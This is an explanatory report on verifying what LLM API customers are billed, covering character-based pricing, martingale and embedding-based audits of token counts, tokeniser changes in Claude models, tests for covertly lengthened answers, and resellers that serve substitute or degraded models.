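Artola Velasco and colleagues tested this method on answers to prompts in English, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. With the small Llama model and an original margin of 40%, the provider still made a profit on 93.3% of answers. The losses came from text with few characters per token, such as answers to non-English prompts. Margins rose slightly for English and Spanish and fell for Russian and Chinese.

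Tokenisers tend to split Russian and Chinese into more tokens than English, so customers who write in those languages pay more under token billing. A single price per character would remove some of that extra cost, but the provider would then earn less from these customers and have less reason to serve them well. The theorem allows different prices for different characters, so a provider could charge more for a Chinese character than for an English letter. That would restore its margin but remove much of the benefit to the customer.

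Charging by the character also gives providers a reason to build more efficient tokenisers. If a new tokeniser represents the same text in 10% fewer tokens, the provider saves the cost of generating them and the customer's bill stays the same. Under token billing, the provider would lose 10% of its revenue.

Chatzi and colleagues suspect that uneven margins may discourage providers from charging by the character, and they propose a remedy, canonical generation, that still charges by the token. The software blocks any token that would make the tokenisation differ from the canonical one. It has to check at every step because, as the researchers prove for the most common kinds of tokeniser, a text that has departed from the canonical split can never return to it.

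Each text then has only one possible token count, which anyone with the right tokeniser can verify. In tests on German text, quality fell little. On a set of maths problems, a Llama model's accuracy stayed at 37%, while a Qwen model's fell from 63% to 62%. Generation took about the same time. But this remedy depends on the provider publishing the tokeniser it uses. Artola Velasco and colleagues warn that a company with a proprietary model could publish a different tokeniser.

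### What charging by the character leaves unsolved

Charging by the character removes the reward for misreporting how a text was split into tokens, but not the reward for writing more text. At $10 per million characters, a provider earns 1.2 cents from an answer of 1,200 characters and 1.8 cents if the model pads it to 1,800. Artola Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could still raise its income by making the model more verbose.

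Charging by the character also would not let buyers check the bill for hidden reasoning, because they cannot count characters they cannot see. A provider could overstate the character count, just as it could overstate the token count. In the 13.68-cent request, the buyer could verify the 1.2 cents for the answer but not the 12 cents for reasoning.

### An audit based on a running total

If prices stay tied to tokens, an outside auditor could check whether a provider reports token counts honestly. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* describes a test in which the auditor sends requests one after another and keeps a running total of the evidence. The test requires access to the model's probabilities.

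For each answer, the auditor estimates how many tokens the model would use on average to write exactly that text. To do this, the auditor has the model write the text again several times, blocking any token that doesn't fit, and then corrects the average for the effect of the blocking. The evidence from answer *i* is the difference between the reported count and this estimate:

*E*ᵢ = reported tokens − estimated average

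The running total starts at 1 and changes with each answer:

*M*ᵢ = *M*ᵢ₋₁ × (1 + *λE*ᵢ)

The weight *λ* determines how strongly each answer affects the total. If the provider is honest, its reports are sometimes above the average and sometimes below, and *E* is zero on average. The expected value of the next total then equals the current total, which makes the process a martingale. The total is like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and repeatedly bets that the provider has overstated its count. These bets are fair if the provider is honest, but the gambler gets steadily richer if it is dishonest.

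The auditor accuses the provider if the total exceeds 20. If the provider is honest, the total behaves like the money of a gambler who starts a fair game with $1 and cannot go into debt. That gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, so the chance of accusing an honest provider is at most 5%. This limit holds however long the audit lasts, so the auditor can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. With many ordinary statistical tests, repeated checking would make a false accusation more likely.

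If *λ* is 0.07, the value used for a small Llama model, and the estimates are exact, a provider that adds one token to every answer makes the total grow by 7% with each answer, so it passes 20 after 45 answers. With two extra tokens per answer, it passes 20 after 23 answers, and with three, after 16. Real audits usually take longer because random variation slows the growth.

The paper's experiments simulated providers running small Llama, Gemma and Ministral models. The researchers audited an honest provider of each model 150 times, with up to 100 requests per audit, and the total never crossed the threshold. When providers overstated their counts, the audit caught them after fewer than about 70 answers. The number needed varied more when the provider reported only plausible tokenisations.

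The paper also proves that the audit will eventually catch any provider that overstates its counts on average, whichever tokens it splits, as long as the provider doesn't change its method and the auditor chooses a suitable weight. However, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later found in *Token Inflation* that a dishonest provider can pass this audit.

The 5% limit on false accusations also depends on the weight *λ*. If *λ* is too large, one unusually short but honest tokenisation could push the total below zero, and the limit would no longer hold. The researchers chose each weight by measuring 400 honest answers and staying 10% below the largest value that was safe for all of them. A more extreme answer could still appear later, although none did in the experiments.

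A greater obstacle is that the auditor needs access to the model. An auditor can run an open-weight model independently, but the owner of a proprietary model would have to cooperate or be forced to. Artola Velasco and colleagues point to Article 74(13) of the European Union's AI Act, which lets authorities demand the source code of high-risk AI systems when other checks have failed. They note that such laws mainly address safety and fundamental rights, not billing, so a regulator might struggle to use them in a dispute over token counts.

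The audit uses only the text and the reported token count, so the provider doesn't have to reveal its tokenisation. An auditor could therefore test old bills that customers had saved, and a provider couldn't avoid detection by billing honestly once the audit began. But the count must cover only the text the auditor has. If it included hidden formatting tokens, for example, an honest provider would appear to be overcharging unless the auditor knew how many to subtract.

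### When the provider changes the tokeniser

A provider that openly adopts a new tokeniser would pass both the buyer's recount and the audit. Its reported token counts can all be accurate while the same text costs more, because the company that sets the price per token also decides what a token is.

In 2026, Anthropic priced Claude Opus 4.7 the same as the previous model, Opus 4.6, at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, but gave it a new tokeniser. It told customers that the same input could produce up to 1.35 times as many tokens. Anthropic said the tokeniser improved how the model processes text, and that the overall effect on token use in an internal coding test was favourable because the model achieved better results for the tokens it used. It advised customers to measure their own traffic.

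Some independent counts were above Anthropic's range. Willison (2026), in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, found that one text's count rose from 5,039 tokens to 7,335, a ratio of 1.46. The Decoder's *First token counts reveal Opus 4.7 costs significantly more than 4.6* reported an average ratio of 1.325 for real material from Claude Code, which is within the range, and 1.47 for technical documentation.

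The effect on bills was smaller than the effect on token counts. Summerville, in *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, analysed more than a million requests from OpenRouter customers who had switched from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7. OpenRouter records the provider's token count for each request alongside its own count, which treats every four ordinary characters as one token. OpenRouter's count doesn't change when a provider adopts a new tokeniser, so the prompt sizes, answer lengths and costs in the table are all based on it.

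| Prompt size (tokens) | Increase in Anthropic's count for equivalent text | Change in length of typical answer | Change in cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2,000 | 45% | −62% | −1.6% |
| 2,000–10,000 | 42% | +4% | +27.2% |
| 10,000–25,000 | 34% | +30% | +25.2% |
| 25,000–50,000 | 32% | +13% | +21.3% |
| 50,000–128,000 | 32% | +19% | +11.9% |
| Over 128,000 | 33% | +26% | +15.3% |

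Costs hardly changed for short prompts because the new model gave much shorter answers. For the longest prompts, 93% of the extra tokens were read from the cache at a tenth of the normal input price. The comparison covers the same customers before and after the switch but not the same requests, so changes in what they asked for may explain some of the difference.

The increase also varied by language. In *What's new in Claude Sonnet 5*, Willison (2026) counted the tokens in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights using the tokenisers of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5. These tokenisers differ in much the same way as those of the two Opus models.

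| Text | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2,356 | 3,341 | 1.42 |
| Spanish | 3,572 | 4,747 | 1.33 |
| Chinese | 3,334 | 3,360 | 1.01 |

Under the old tokeniser, the Chinese version used 42% more tokens than the English one. Under the new tokeniser, the two counts are almost equal, but only because the English count rose while the Chinese count barely changed.

With Sonnet 5, Anthropic eventually offset the change by lowering the price. When the model launched in June, Anthropic planned to charge an introductory price of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, then $3 and $15, the same as for Sonnet 4.6. Willison called this "effectively a 30% price increase". Anthropic's documentation now lists $2 and $10 with no end date. At these rates, generating the English declaration costs 3.3 cents with Sonnet 5, compared with 3.5 cents with Sonnet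 4.6. The price per token has fallen by a third, but the English text is only about 5% cheaper, while the Chinese version is about a third cheaper. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide*, the next Sonnet model keeps the same tokeniser and almost all the same prices.

None of this shows that Anthropic changed its tokeniser to raise revenue. It announced the change and offers a tool that lets customers count their input tokens before they pay. Unlike misreporting the token count, using a finer tokeniser makes the provider do more work, because the model must generate the additional tokens. But if the profit on each token stays the same, a text that takes 40% more tokens earns 40% more profit. Under a fixed price per character, the customer would have paid the same for the same text, and Anthropic would have had to absorb the extra cost or raise its price openly.

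Changes of tokeniser also complicate claims that a model has become more verbose. Artificial Analysis found that Sonnet 5 used about 40% more output tokens per task than Sonnet 4.6. If Artificial Analysis relied on Anthropic's counts, and the new tokeniser produces about 30% more tokens for the same text, the text itself grew by only about 8%.

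## Checking the count of reasoning tokens that stay hidden

An auditor can recount the tokens in a visible answer, but most of the charge for a hard question is for reasoning that only the provider may read. The auditor therefore has to verify the length of a text without seeing it. Sharing the reasoning with auditors would be simpler, but providers fear it would be copied, and every auditor who holds it could leak it.

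*Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* comes from the research group that designed CoIn and PALACE, two audits for hidden reasoning. CoIn samples a disguised record of the reasoning, while PALACE estimates from the question and the answer how long the reasoning should have been.

### A sealed record of the reasoning

*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assumes an independent auditor who sees the question, the answer and the billed token counts, but not the reasoning or the model. A dishonest provider might generate 3,000 reasoning tokens and bill for 3,600. If it expects a check, it might also add 600 tokens of filler that takes little compute to produce, so that its record matches the bill.

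CoIn uses embeddings to conceal the reasoning. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a piece of text, and texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The provider splits the reasoning into blocks of, for example, 256 tokens and gives each token a fingerprint made of two embeddings, one for the token and one for its block. The auditor chooses the program that computes the embeddings, and the provider runs it.

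The provider then seals the fingerprints with a hash function, which turns any data into a short code. The same data always produces the same code, even a tiny change produces a completely different one, and nobody can work out the data from the code. Suppose the reasoning has only four tokens, with fingerprints *F*₁ to *F*₄. The provider hashes each fingerprint, then hashes the codes in pairs until one code, the root, is left:

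*h*₁ = *H*(*F*₁), *h*₂ = *H*(*F*₂), *h*₃ = *H*(*F*₃), *h*₄ = *H*(*F*₄)

*h*₁₂ = *H*(*h*₁, *h*₂), *h*₃₄ = *H*(*h*₃, *h*₄)

*root* = *H*(*h*₁₂, *h*₃₄)

This structure is called a hash tree, or Merkle tree. The auditor receives only the root at first. To check the third token, the auditor asks for its fingerprint, *F*₃, and the codes *h*₄ and *h*₁₂. The auditor then computes *h*₃ from *F*₃, combines it with *h*₄ to get *h*₃₄, and combines that with *h*₁₂. If the result equals the root, *F*₃ was in the record when the provider sealed it. A fingerprint that the provider invented after hearing the request would lead to a different root. Longer reasoning adds few steps to the check because each level of the tree has half as many codes as the one below. With 3,000 tokens, the auditor needs 12 codes besides the fingerprint.

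A provider that bills for 3,600 tokens needs 3,600 fingerprints in its record. But a matching root doesn't prove that the model generated all of those tokens, because the provider could have fingerprinted 600 tokens of filler along with the rest. CoIn uses two small neural networks to detect filler. One scores how well a sample of tokens fits the block they came from, and the other scores how well the block fits the answer.

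By default, the auditor starts with 30% of the blocks and samples 10% of the tokens in each. For 3,000 tokens, that means sampling about 100 tokens from four of the 12 blocks. In the simpler version of the audit, the provider passes if the average score on each comparison is above 0.6. Otherwise, the auditor draws another block and tries again until the provider passes or no blocks are left. These repeated chances reduce false accusations against honest providers but also make it easier for dishonest ones to pass. If the provider never passes, the customer can ask it to justify the bill by disclosing the reasoning.

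### What CoIn catches

The researchers tested CoIn on reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, whose full text is public. They used five sets of questions and reserved 1,000 examples from each for testing. To imitate dishonest providers, they added five kinds of filler, from random tokens to passages of reasoning about other questions.

CoIn detected large amounts of filler more reliably than small amounts. The better version of the audit replaces the fixed threshold of 0.6 with another small neural network that evaluates all the scores together. When the filler was three times as long as the real reasoning, which would quadruple the reasoning charge, this version caught up to 94.7% of cases on average. When the filler added only 10%, CoIn caught 40.1%.

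The table shows how often each of the two scorers was right when used alone. The researchers left one set of maths questions out of the training data to test whether the scorers would work on unfamiliar material.

| Subject | Tokens and block: padded text caught | Tokens and block: honest text passed | Block and answer: padded text caught | Block and answer: honest text passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
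| Medicine | 87.3% | 82.0% | 94.5% | 87.9% |
| Programming | 87.2% | 80.4% | 94.1% | 90.3% |
| Maths | 88.4% | 87.2% | 94.9% | 87.1% |
| General reasoning | 84.5% | 79.0% | 95.8% | 86.5% |
| Maths (not in training) | 88.4% | 86.0% | 94.7% | 87.9% |

The scorers rejected 12 to 17% of honest text on average. Some honest reasoning has little visible connection to the answer, because models try approaches and abandon them. When the researchers gave a language model the honest blocks that the second scorer had rejected, it also judged that 36.7% of them were not reasoning that led to the answer. An audit that looks for irrelevant text will sometimes mistake an abandoned approach for padding.

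Sun and colleagues acknowledge that CoIn is weak against small amounts of padding, but note that a provider gains less from them. The gain can still be large when the customer is a heavy user. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which introduced PALACE, cites a single test of OpenAI's o3 model that used 111 million tokens and cost $66,772, more than 60% of it for hidden reasoning. Overstating the reasoning by 10% would have added about $4,000 to the bill.

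Repeated audits help if the provider pads every request. If CoIn wrongly flags 5% of honest requests, then in 100 audits an honest provider would be flagged about five times, while a provider that added 10% to every request would be flagged about 40 times. But a provider that padded only one request in 20 by the same amount would be flagged about seven times, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

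CoIn keeps most of the reasoning secret. With 256-token blocks, an audit of an honest provider exposed the embeddings of 38% of the blocks on average, and less than 4% of the tokens. Larger blocks need fewer rounds of checking but expose more, up to 49% with 1,024-token blocks. To test how much a dishonest auditor could learn, the researchers had a language model reconstruct blocks from 100 maths examples, using the exposed tokens and related documents. The reconstructions kept much of the meaning but little of the wording. A provider might still object, because a competitor could find the meaning valuable.

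The provider also has to agree to compute the embeddings, build the tree for each response and answer the auditor's requests. This takes little computation, but a provider that intends to cheat has no reason to volunteer.

### Predicting the length from outside

PALACE needs less cooperation, because the provider only has to release a set of examples before the audit. Each example contains a question, the model's full reasoning and the answer. The auditor uses these examples to train a small language model to predict how many reasoning tokens a question took.

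Training starts with general questions and continues separately for each subject and each commercial model. In this later stage, the predictor makes several guesses for each example, and training favours the guesses that score above the group's average. The score depends on the relative error:

*Score* = max(0, 1 − |*guess* − *truth*| ÷ *truth*)

If the true length is 3,000 tokens, a guess of 2,400 scores 0.8, and a guess of 6,000 or more scores zero.

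When a customer submits a question and answer, a small classifier identifies the subject and loads the matching version of the predictor. The predictor also receives the lengths of the question and the answer, reasons about the problem's difficulty, and estimates the number of reasoning tokens. The auditor allows a margin around that estimate and flags the bill if the reported count falls outside it. If the estimate is 2,000 tokens and the margin is 33%, a bill for 2,624 passes and one for 3,000 does not. A provider becomes suspect when the auditor flags many of its bills, or when its total is far above the predicted total.

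PALACE's test data also came from DeepSeek-R1, along with a smaller model trained on its output. The table shows the results for a predictor with 3 billion parameters. The last column compares the predicted and true totals for the whole set of questions.

| Subject | Predictions within 33% of the truth | Average error | Error in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reasoning | 87.3% | 17.8% | 6.3% |
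| Maths | 62.4% | 30.6% | 6.7% |
| Programming | 59.9% | 34.8% | 5.6% |
| Medicine | 59.1% | 34.1% | 13.6% |

A simpler predictor that used only the lengths of the question and the answer did worse than PALACE in every subject. Its predictions were within 33% of the truth 68% of the time for general reasoning and 27% of the time for maths. But some of PALACE's success reflects how similar many of the examples were in length. In the general set, about three fifths of the examples used between 500 and 1,100 reasoning tokens. Guessing 800 for every question would have been within 33% of the truth roughly half the time. The medical examples covered a similar range, so PALACE's 59% there is only slightly better than a fixed guess. Maths and programming were harder to guess because their lengths ranged from under 2,000 tokens to well over 8,000.

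For a business with thousands of requests, the error in the total matters more than the errors in single predictions. Random errors largely cancel out over a large set, but adding more requests doesn't correct a predictor that tends to guess too low or too high. If a provider padded every request by 5%, the padding would be smaller than the error in all four totals. The predictor also needs new examples from the provider for each new model.

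### Why an honest count is hard to predict

Even a perfect predictor could give only the average reasoning length for a question, because the length varies from one run to the next. *Fuel Gauge* (2026) models this variation with a chance of stopping at each token. If that chance were a constant *p*, the average length would be 1/*p* and the standard deviation, a measure of typical spread, would be √(1 − *p*)/*p*, which is almost the same when *p* is small. Reasoning that averaged 3,000 tokens would then have a standard deviation of about 3,000 tokens.

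Real models vary less than that, because they tend to stop once they finish the problem. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues described earlier, which repeated contest maths problems six times, the standard deviation was 13% of the average for Gemini 3 Flash, 24% for GPT-5.2 and 38% for GPT-5 Mini. The table uses these figures to estimate how a perfect predictor would perform. It assumes that lengths follow a bell curve and that the auditor flags any bill more than 33% above the average for the question.

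| Model | Honest bills flagged | Bills padded by 20% flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.6% | 20% |
| GPT-5.2 | 8% | 33% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 19% | 39% |

A narrower margin would catch more padding but also flag more accurate bills. If the predictor had no bias, the difference between the columns would become visible across many bills.

*Fuel Gauge* offers a more optimistic hypothesis, that the question alone can predict reasoning length. It found that reasoning length tracks how accurate models are on a benchmark, but a pattern across benchmarks is better evidence about averages than about single requests. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) found that models' internal state at the start of their reasoning predicted its length poorly on most tasks. The exceptions were tasks where the reasoning grew in proportion to the length of the input. An outside auditor has the advantage of seeing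 the finished answer, but if the model itself contains little information about the length at the start, the question probably doesn't determine it either.

Token counts are even harder to check for agents, because token use on the same task can differ by a factor of up to 30 between runs. *TokenCast* (2026) cites this figure from an earlier study of coding agents, *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026). In that study, models' forecasts of their own token use were consistently too low, so an auditor who relied on them would accuse honest providers of inflating their counts.

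Averages can also differ for reasons other than fraud. *The Price of Thinking* sent 30 contest maths problems to Claude Sonnet 5, five times each, in two ways. Half the requests asked for high effort, and the other half left the setting out, which also means high effort according to Anthropic's documentation. The two should have cost the same, but the explicit requests averaged 8.0 cents and the others 7.0 cents. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.2 to 2.0 cents, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, and accuracy was about the same. An auditor who found a similar gap of 15% between a bill and a prediction might suspect padding even if there was none.

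### Evidence from the company under audit

CoIn and PALACE can miss large over-reporting by a provider that knows how they work, which is a more basic weakness than noise. Hoque and colleagues showed this with a simulated provider, and found that the martingale audit of visible text had the same weakness.

| Audit | What it checks | What the provider controls | Over-reporting that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
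| CoIn | Whether blocks of reasoning fit together and fit the answer | The record of the reasoning | Up to 1,469% on average |
| PALACE | Whether the count is close to a prediction | The answer and the training examples | Up to 247% on average |
| Martingale audit | Whether reported counts are consistent overall | The reported counts | 50.85% |

A customer who owed $100 for reasoning would pay $1,569 at the CoIn figure. The martingale result is smaller but in one way more worrying, because the auditor in that test could read the full reasoning.

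Hoque and colleagues trace these failures to two features that the audits share. First, each audit checks a substitute for the token count, such as whether the text fits the answer or the length is plausible. A dishonest provider can pass with fitting text that the model never generated or a plausible length that is false. Second, the provider supplies the evidence, so the audit depends on the material that a dishonest provider has most reason to manipulate. Accountants avoid this problem by confirming a company's balance with its bank instead of relying on the company's ledger, but auditors of hidden reasoning have no comparable independent source.

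These results are consistent with CoIn's 94.7% detection rate. Sun and colleagues chose their kinds of filler in advance, so that rate applies to a provider that pads its record without adapting to the audit. Hoque and colleagues studied a provider that does adapt, as a company with money at stake might.

The 1,469% figure comes from one of CoIn's five sets of questions and from reasoning of at most seven blocks, or about 1,800 tokens. Shorter reasoning generally allowed more inflation, so the figure may not apply to models that reason for tens of thousands of tokens. Customers would notice if their bills rose almost sixteenfold. Inflation of 20 or 30% is the more realistic danger, because it could get past the audit without customers noticing.

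Auditors can make cheating harder by taking some of the evidence out of the provider's control. When the auditor chose CoIn's scorer only after the provider had sealed its record, the share of fabricated blocks that passed fell from 73% to at most 28%. PALACE could use training examples that the auditor had verified independently. Hoque and colleagues conclude that current audits "can discourage overcharging but cannot guarantee accurate billing". They examined only three audits, so they do not claim that a robust one is impossible. They expect stronger guarantees to require evidence tied to the computation itself, such as signed records from protected hardware or cryptographic proofs. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) takes that approach.

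### What a passed audit is worth

The existing audits are best at catching careless inflation. Suppose a software error makes a provider bill every reasoning token twice. With GPT-5.2's natural variation and a perfect predictor, a test with a 33% margin would flag about 92% of the doubled bills and 8% of accurate ones, so a few dozen requests would be enough to reveal the error. The test would also catch a reseller that doubles every count without studying how its customers check their bills.

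A business could therefore treat repeated failures as grounds for a closer inspection, perhaps under a confidentiality agreement. Any reasoning the provider disclosed later would have to reproduce the original root in CoIn's sealed record, so the provider could not write a more convincing version after the dispute began. It could, however, have sealed a false version from the start.

A pass is much weaker evidence than a failure, because a dishonest provider would also pass if it padded only a little or prepared for the test. If customers took a pass as proof of honest billing, they might stop watching their own costs, and the audit would then protect the provider more than the customers.

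## Detecting services that secretly lengthen answers

The audits described so far check whether a bill matches what the model generated. Covert lengthening passes them all, because the model does generate the extra tokens and the provider counts them correctly. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* measures how much a provider could lengthen answers this way and proposes a test that any customer can run with ordinary requests.

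The paper's definition covers any undisclosed change by a provider that raises the number of billed output tokens, even if the provider says the change improves the answers. A hidden instruction to explain everything thoroughly would count, but openly selling a model that gives long answers would not. The definition therefore includes both fraud and unannounced product decisions, which a test based on length cannot tell apart.

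### Much longer answers, nearly the same accuracy

A provider can lengthen answers by changing the instructions in the prompt, adding to the question, or altering the model itself. The researchers built and tested five such interventions on four open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using 500 multiple-choice science questions.

Every intervention made every model's average answer at least 10.2 times as long. Accuracy fell by only 1.88 percentage points on average, from 77.9%. It rose to 79.8% with a hidden instruction and fell to 71.4% with the most damaging intervention.

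Customers would notice some of these interventions more easily than others. The researchers had GPT-5.6 judge whether samples of the answers looked natural. The pass rate was 98.5% for ordinary answers, 97% for those written under the hidden instruction, and only 25% for those from retrained models. The retrained models' answers were by far the longest and often repeated themselves. A provider that wanted to avoid attention would have to lengthen its answers by less.

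A tenfold increase also overstates the effect on most paid work. Without any intervention, the models answered these questions in an average of 4 to 28 tokens, so even a short explanation multiplied the length. The Llama model went from 19 tokens to 266 under the hidden instruction. At the output price of GPT-6 Astra, the 248 extra tokens would cost about 1 cent. Adding 248 tokens to a 2,000-token report would make it only 12% longer. The paper does not test how much a provider could add to longer tasks.

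### Why a second push adds little

The researchers use the term "saturation" for the diminishing effect of stronger or combined interventions. When they strengthened an intervention step by step, the first step added most of the length. When they combined two interventions, the second added less length in 19 of 20 comparisons than it would have added alone. In four of those 19, the answers were shorter than with the first intervention only.

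They attribute this to the stop token, which ends an answer. The first intervention sharply lowered the token's average probability, and later ones hardly lowered it further because it was already low.

Part of this pattern is arithmetic, however. The stop token is usually likely at the last step of an answer and unlikely at all the others, so its average probability is lower in a long answer, whatever made the answer long. If the token were certain at the end and impossible before it, the average would be 1 in 5 for a four-token answer and 1 in 170 for a 169-token answer. The averages are therefore weak evidence of why lengthening levels off. The audit doesn't depend on knowing why, because the researchers measured the levelling off directly.

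### Asking each question twice

The auditor chooses 20 questions and sends each one twice, as separate requests. The first request contains only the question. The second adds a line asking the model to explain its reasoning before answering. A model that normally answers briefly will write much more the second time. If the provider has already lengthened the first answer, the second will be only a little longer, or even shorter.

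Let *L*₀ be the number of tokens in the first answer and *L*₁ the number in the second. The auditor calculates

*Growth* = (*L*₁ − *L*₀) ÷ (*L*₀ + 1)

Each question scores two points if the second answer is no longer than the first, one point if growth is positive but no more than 0.6, and no points if growth is above 0.6. The auditor adds up the three highest scores among the 20 questions and raises an alarm if the total is at least 3. The table shows this rule applied to invented answers from two services.

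| Question | Service A, tokens | Growth | Points | Service B, tokens | Growth | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20, then 90 | 3.33 | 0 | 260, then 300 | 0.15 | 1 |
| 2 | 25, then 80 | 2.12 | 0 | 240, then 225 | Negative | 2 |
| 3 | 60, then 85 | 0.41 | 1 | 310, then 420 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 4 | 15, then 110 | 5.94 | 0 | 180, then 330 | 0.83 | 0 |

If the other 16 questions score 0, Service A totals 1 and passes. Service B totals 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, which triggers the alarm.

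The rule uses only the three highest scores because a cautious provider might lengthen only some answers, and an average over all 20 questions would hide them. Since each question scores at most two points, an alarm can result from two strange answers but not from one.

A provider would also find it hard to evade the test by behaving well only when it suspects a check. If it recognises the request for reasoning and doesn't lengthen that answer, the growth is smaller and looks more suspicious. It would instead have to recognise the plain question, which looks like any other customer's request. The paper does not cover a provider that lengthens answers most when customers ask for detail, which could make the growth look normal again.

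An audit takes 40 requests. Even if every answer ran to 300 tokens, the output would cost 48 cents at GPT-6 Astra's price.

### What the audit catches and misses

To imitate cautious providers, the researchers varied the share of requests that a simulated provider lengthened, from none to all. The audit flagged the provider 85.1% of the time, averaged over that range, the four models and the five interventions. This average includes providers that lengthened almost nothing, so the rate is higher for a provider that lengthens most answers and lower for one that rarely does.

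Two other methods did worse on the same measure. Comparing the service's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model reached 71.7%, and comparing answer lengths with a record of earlier honest answers reached 66.7%. Using 50 questions instead of 20 raised the paired audit's figure to 94.4%.

False alarms were rare, but their rate varied with harmless settings such as the system prompt. It averaged 0.02% when the models had no system prompt and 1.83% when the prompt was "You are a helpful assistant." For the largest Qwen model, adding that prompt raised the rate from 0.09% to 7.3%. The researchers tested only two short system prompts, and real services often use much longer ones.

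The audit is much weaker against modest lengthening, and a provider that made every answer 20% longer would probably pass. Suppose a model normally answers a question in 20 tokens, or in 90 when asked for its reasoning. If a provider pads the plain answer to 30 tokens and leaves the longer one unchanged, growth is still 1.94 and the question scores nothing. The provider would have to pad the plain answer to 56 tokens, almost three times its normal length, before the question scored a point.

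The paper also assumes that the customer can see every token billed as output, so the audit does not cover hidden reasoning.

### Seven alarms among 15 services

The researchers ran the audit once on each of 15 third-party services that sold access to OpenAI's models, and it flagged seven. The paper does not name the services but lists the model each one advertised.

| Advertised model | Services | Scores | Alarms |
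|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 1, 3, 3 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2 | 0, 3 | 1 |
| codex-auto-review | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Seven alarms are too many to attribute to chance if the laboratory false-alarm rates apply. Even at the highest of those rates, 7.3%, an auditor would expect about one false alarm among 15 honest services. But the rates come from four open-weight models that answered in a few tokens, and none of the 15 services advertised any of those models.

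The results may depend more on the model than on the seller. The test flagged none of the four services selling GPT-4o mini, but seven of the other 11. If seven of the 15 services had been flagged at random, the chance that all four GPT-4o mini sellers would be missed is about 5%. A newer model might explain its answers without being asked, so a request for reasoning would add little to them even on an honest service.

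Hidden reasoning could also distort the scores of the GPT-5 models. If a service's output count included this reasoning, the second count could be smaller than the first by chance, because its length varies widely even between identical requests.

The two services that advertised GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0 and 3, which is some evidence that the model alone doesn't explain the scores. One of them may have been lengthening its answers or serving a different model. But each service was audited only once, and a three-point difference could come from just two questions.

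Six of the seven flagged services scored 3 out of a possible 6, and the other scored 4. If the researchers had set the threshold at 4, they would have flagged only one service. They chose the threshold before the test, so they did not adjust it to produce more alarms, but the result still depends heavily on that choice.

An auditor could largely settle the question by running the same 40 requests on OpenAI's own service for each model. If GPT-5.4 mini scored 3 there too, the alarms would reflect how the model writes. The paper includes no such comparison, and it acknowledges that the services' setup is unknown and that an alarm does not prove deliberate lengthening.

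### Resellers and the companies that build the models

All 15 services were third parties, so they provide little evidence about OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A reseller receives the customer's request, forwards it to a model and sends back the answer. It can change the request, choose a different model or report a different token count. The company that built the advertised model may not know about these changes.

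The reseller OpenRouter says which company handles each request. Others sell access where the model's maker does not offer it, or well below the official price. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes a large open market of "transfer stations" that sell Claude to students, professors and programmers for as little as 10% of Anthropic's price.

The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) describes a service with about 880 users that charged 5 to 15% of the official price. A reseller charging so little cannot be buying its tokens at the official rate. This one advertised that it pooled accounts holding free credits, such as the $100 that Amazon's cloud gives new customers.

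A reseller that works this way earns between $5 and $15 from a $100 credit, whether it spends the credit on a few long answers or many short ones. If credits are scarce, longer answers earn it nothing extra, but serving a cheaper model makes the credits last longer while customers pay the same price. A reseller that buys tokens at the official price and adds a markup does profit from longer answers, but it too would usually make more by substituting a cheaper model.

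### Customers who did not get the model they paid for

Field audits have mostly found evidence that services supply the wrong model or reduced quality. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied what they call shadow APIs, resellers that offer leading models in restricted regions without disclosing where their access comes from. They searched the published code of research papers for resellers' web addresses in place of official ones, which led them to 17 services and 187 papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. If a service ran a different model from the one it advertised, papers that used it may have attributed their results to the wrong model.

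The researchers tested only three of the 17 services, with eight models on each, between September and December 2025. They sent questions designed to bring out differences between models and compared the answers with a library of known models' responses. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers most closely matched a model other than the one on sale. Two of the three services sold a "GPT-5" whose answers most closely resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

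The method was wrong about 4% of the time on services the researchers had set up themselves, so error alone is unlikely to explain 11 mismatches. But four of the 11 don't look like fraud, because the closest match was a larger or newer relative of the advertised model, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini. A dishonest reseller would have little reason to make that change, and the method may have confused similar models.

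Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers matched the right model on all three resellers, but it answered only about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly there, compared with 83.8% on Google's service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had switched off or reduced the model's reasoning to save money. Cutting off or altering the requests could have had a similar effect. Either way, these customers received too little work rather than padded answers.

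Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, found similar differences among ten commercial resellers. They trained a program to recognise models by features such as the number of reasoning steps and the accuracy of the answers. It recognised 97% of answers from OpenAI's own GPT-5 service as GPT-5. For the nine resellers that sold GPT-5, it recognised more than 90% of answers from four of them, but 48%, 35% and 13% from the lowest three.

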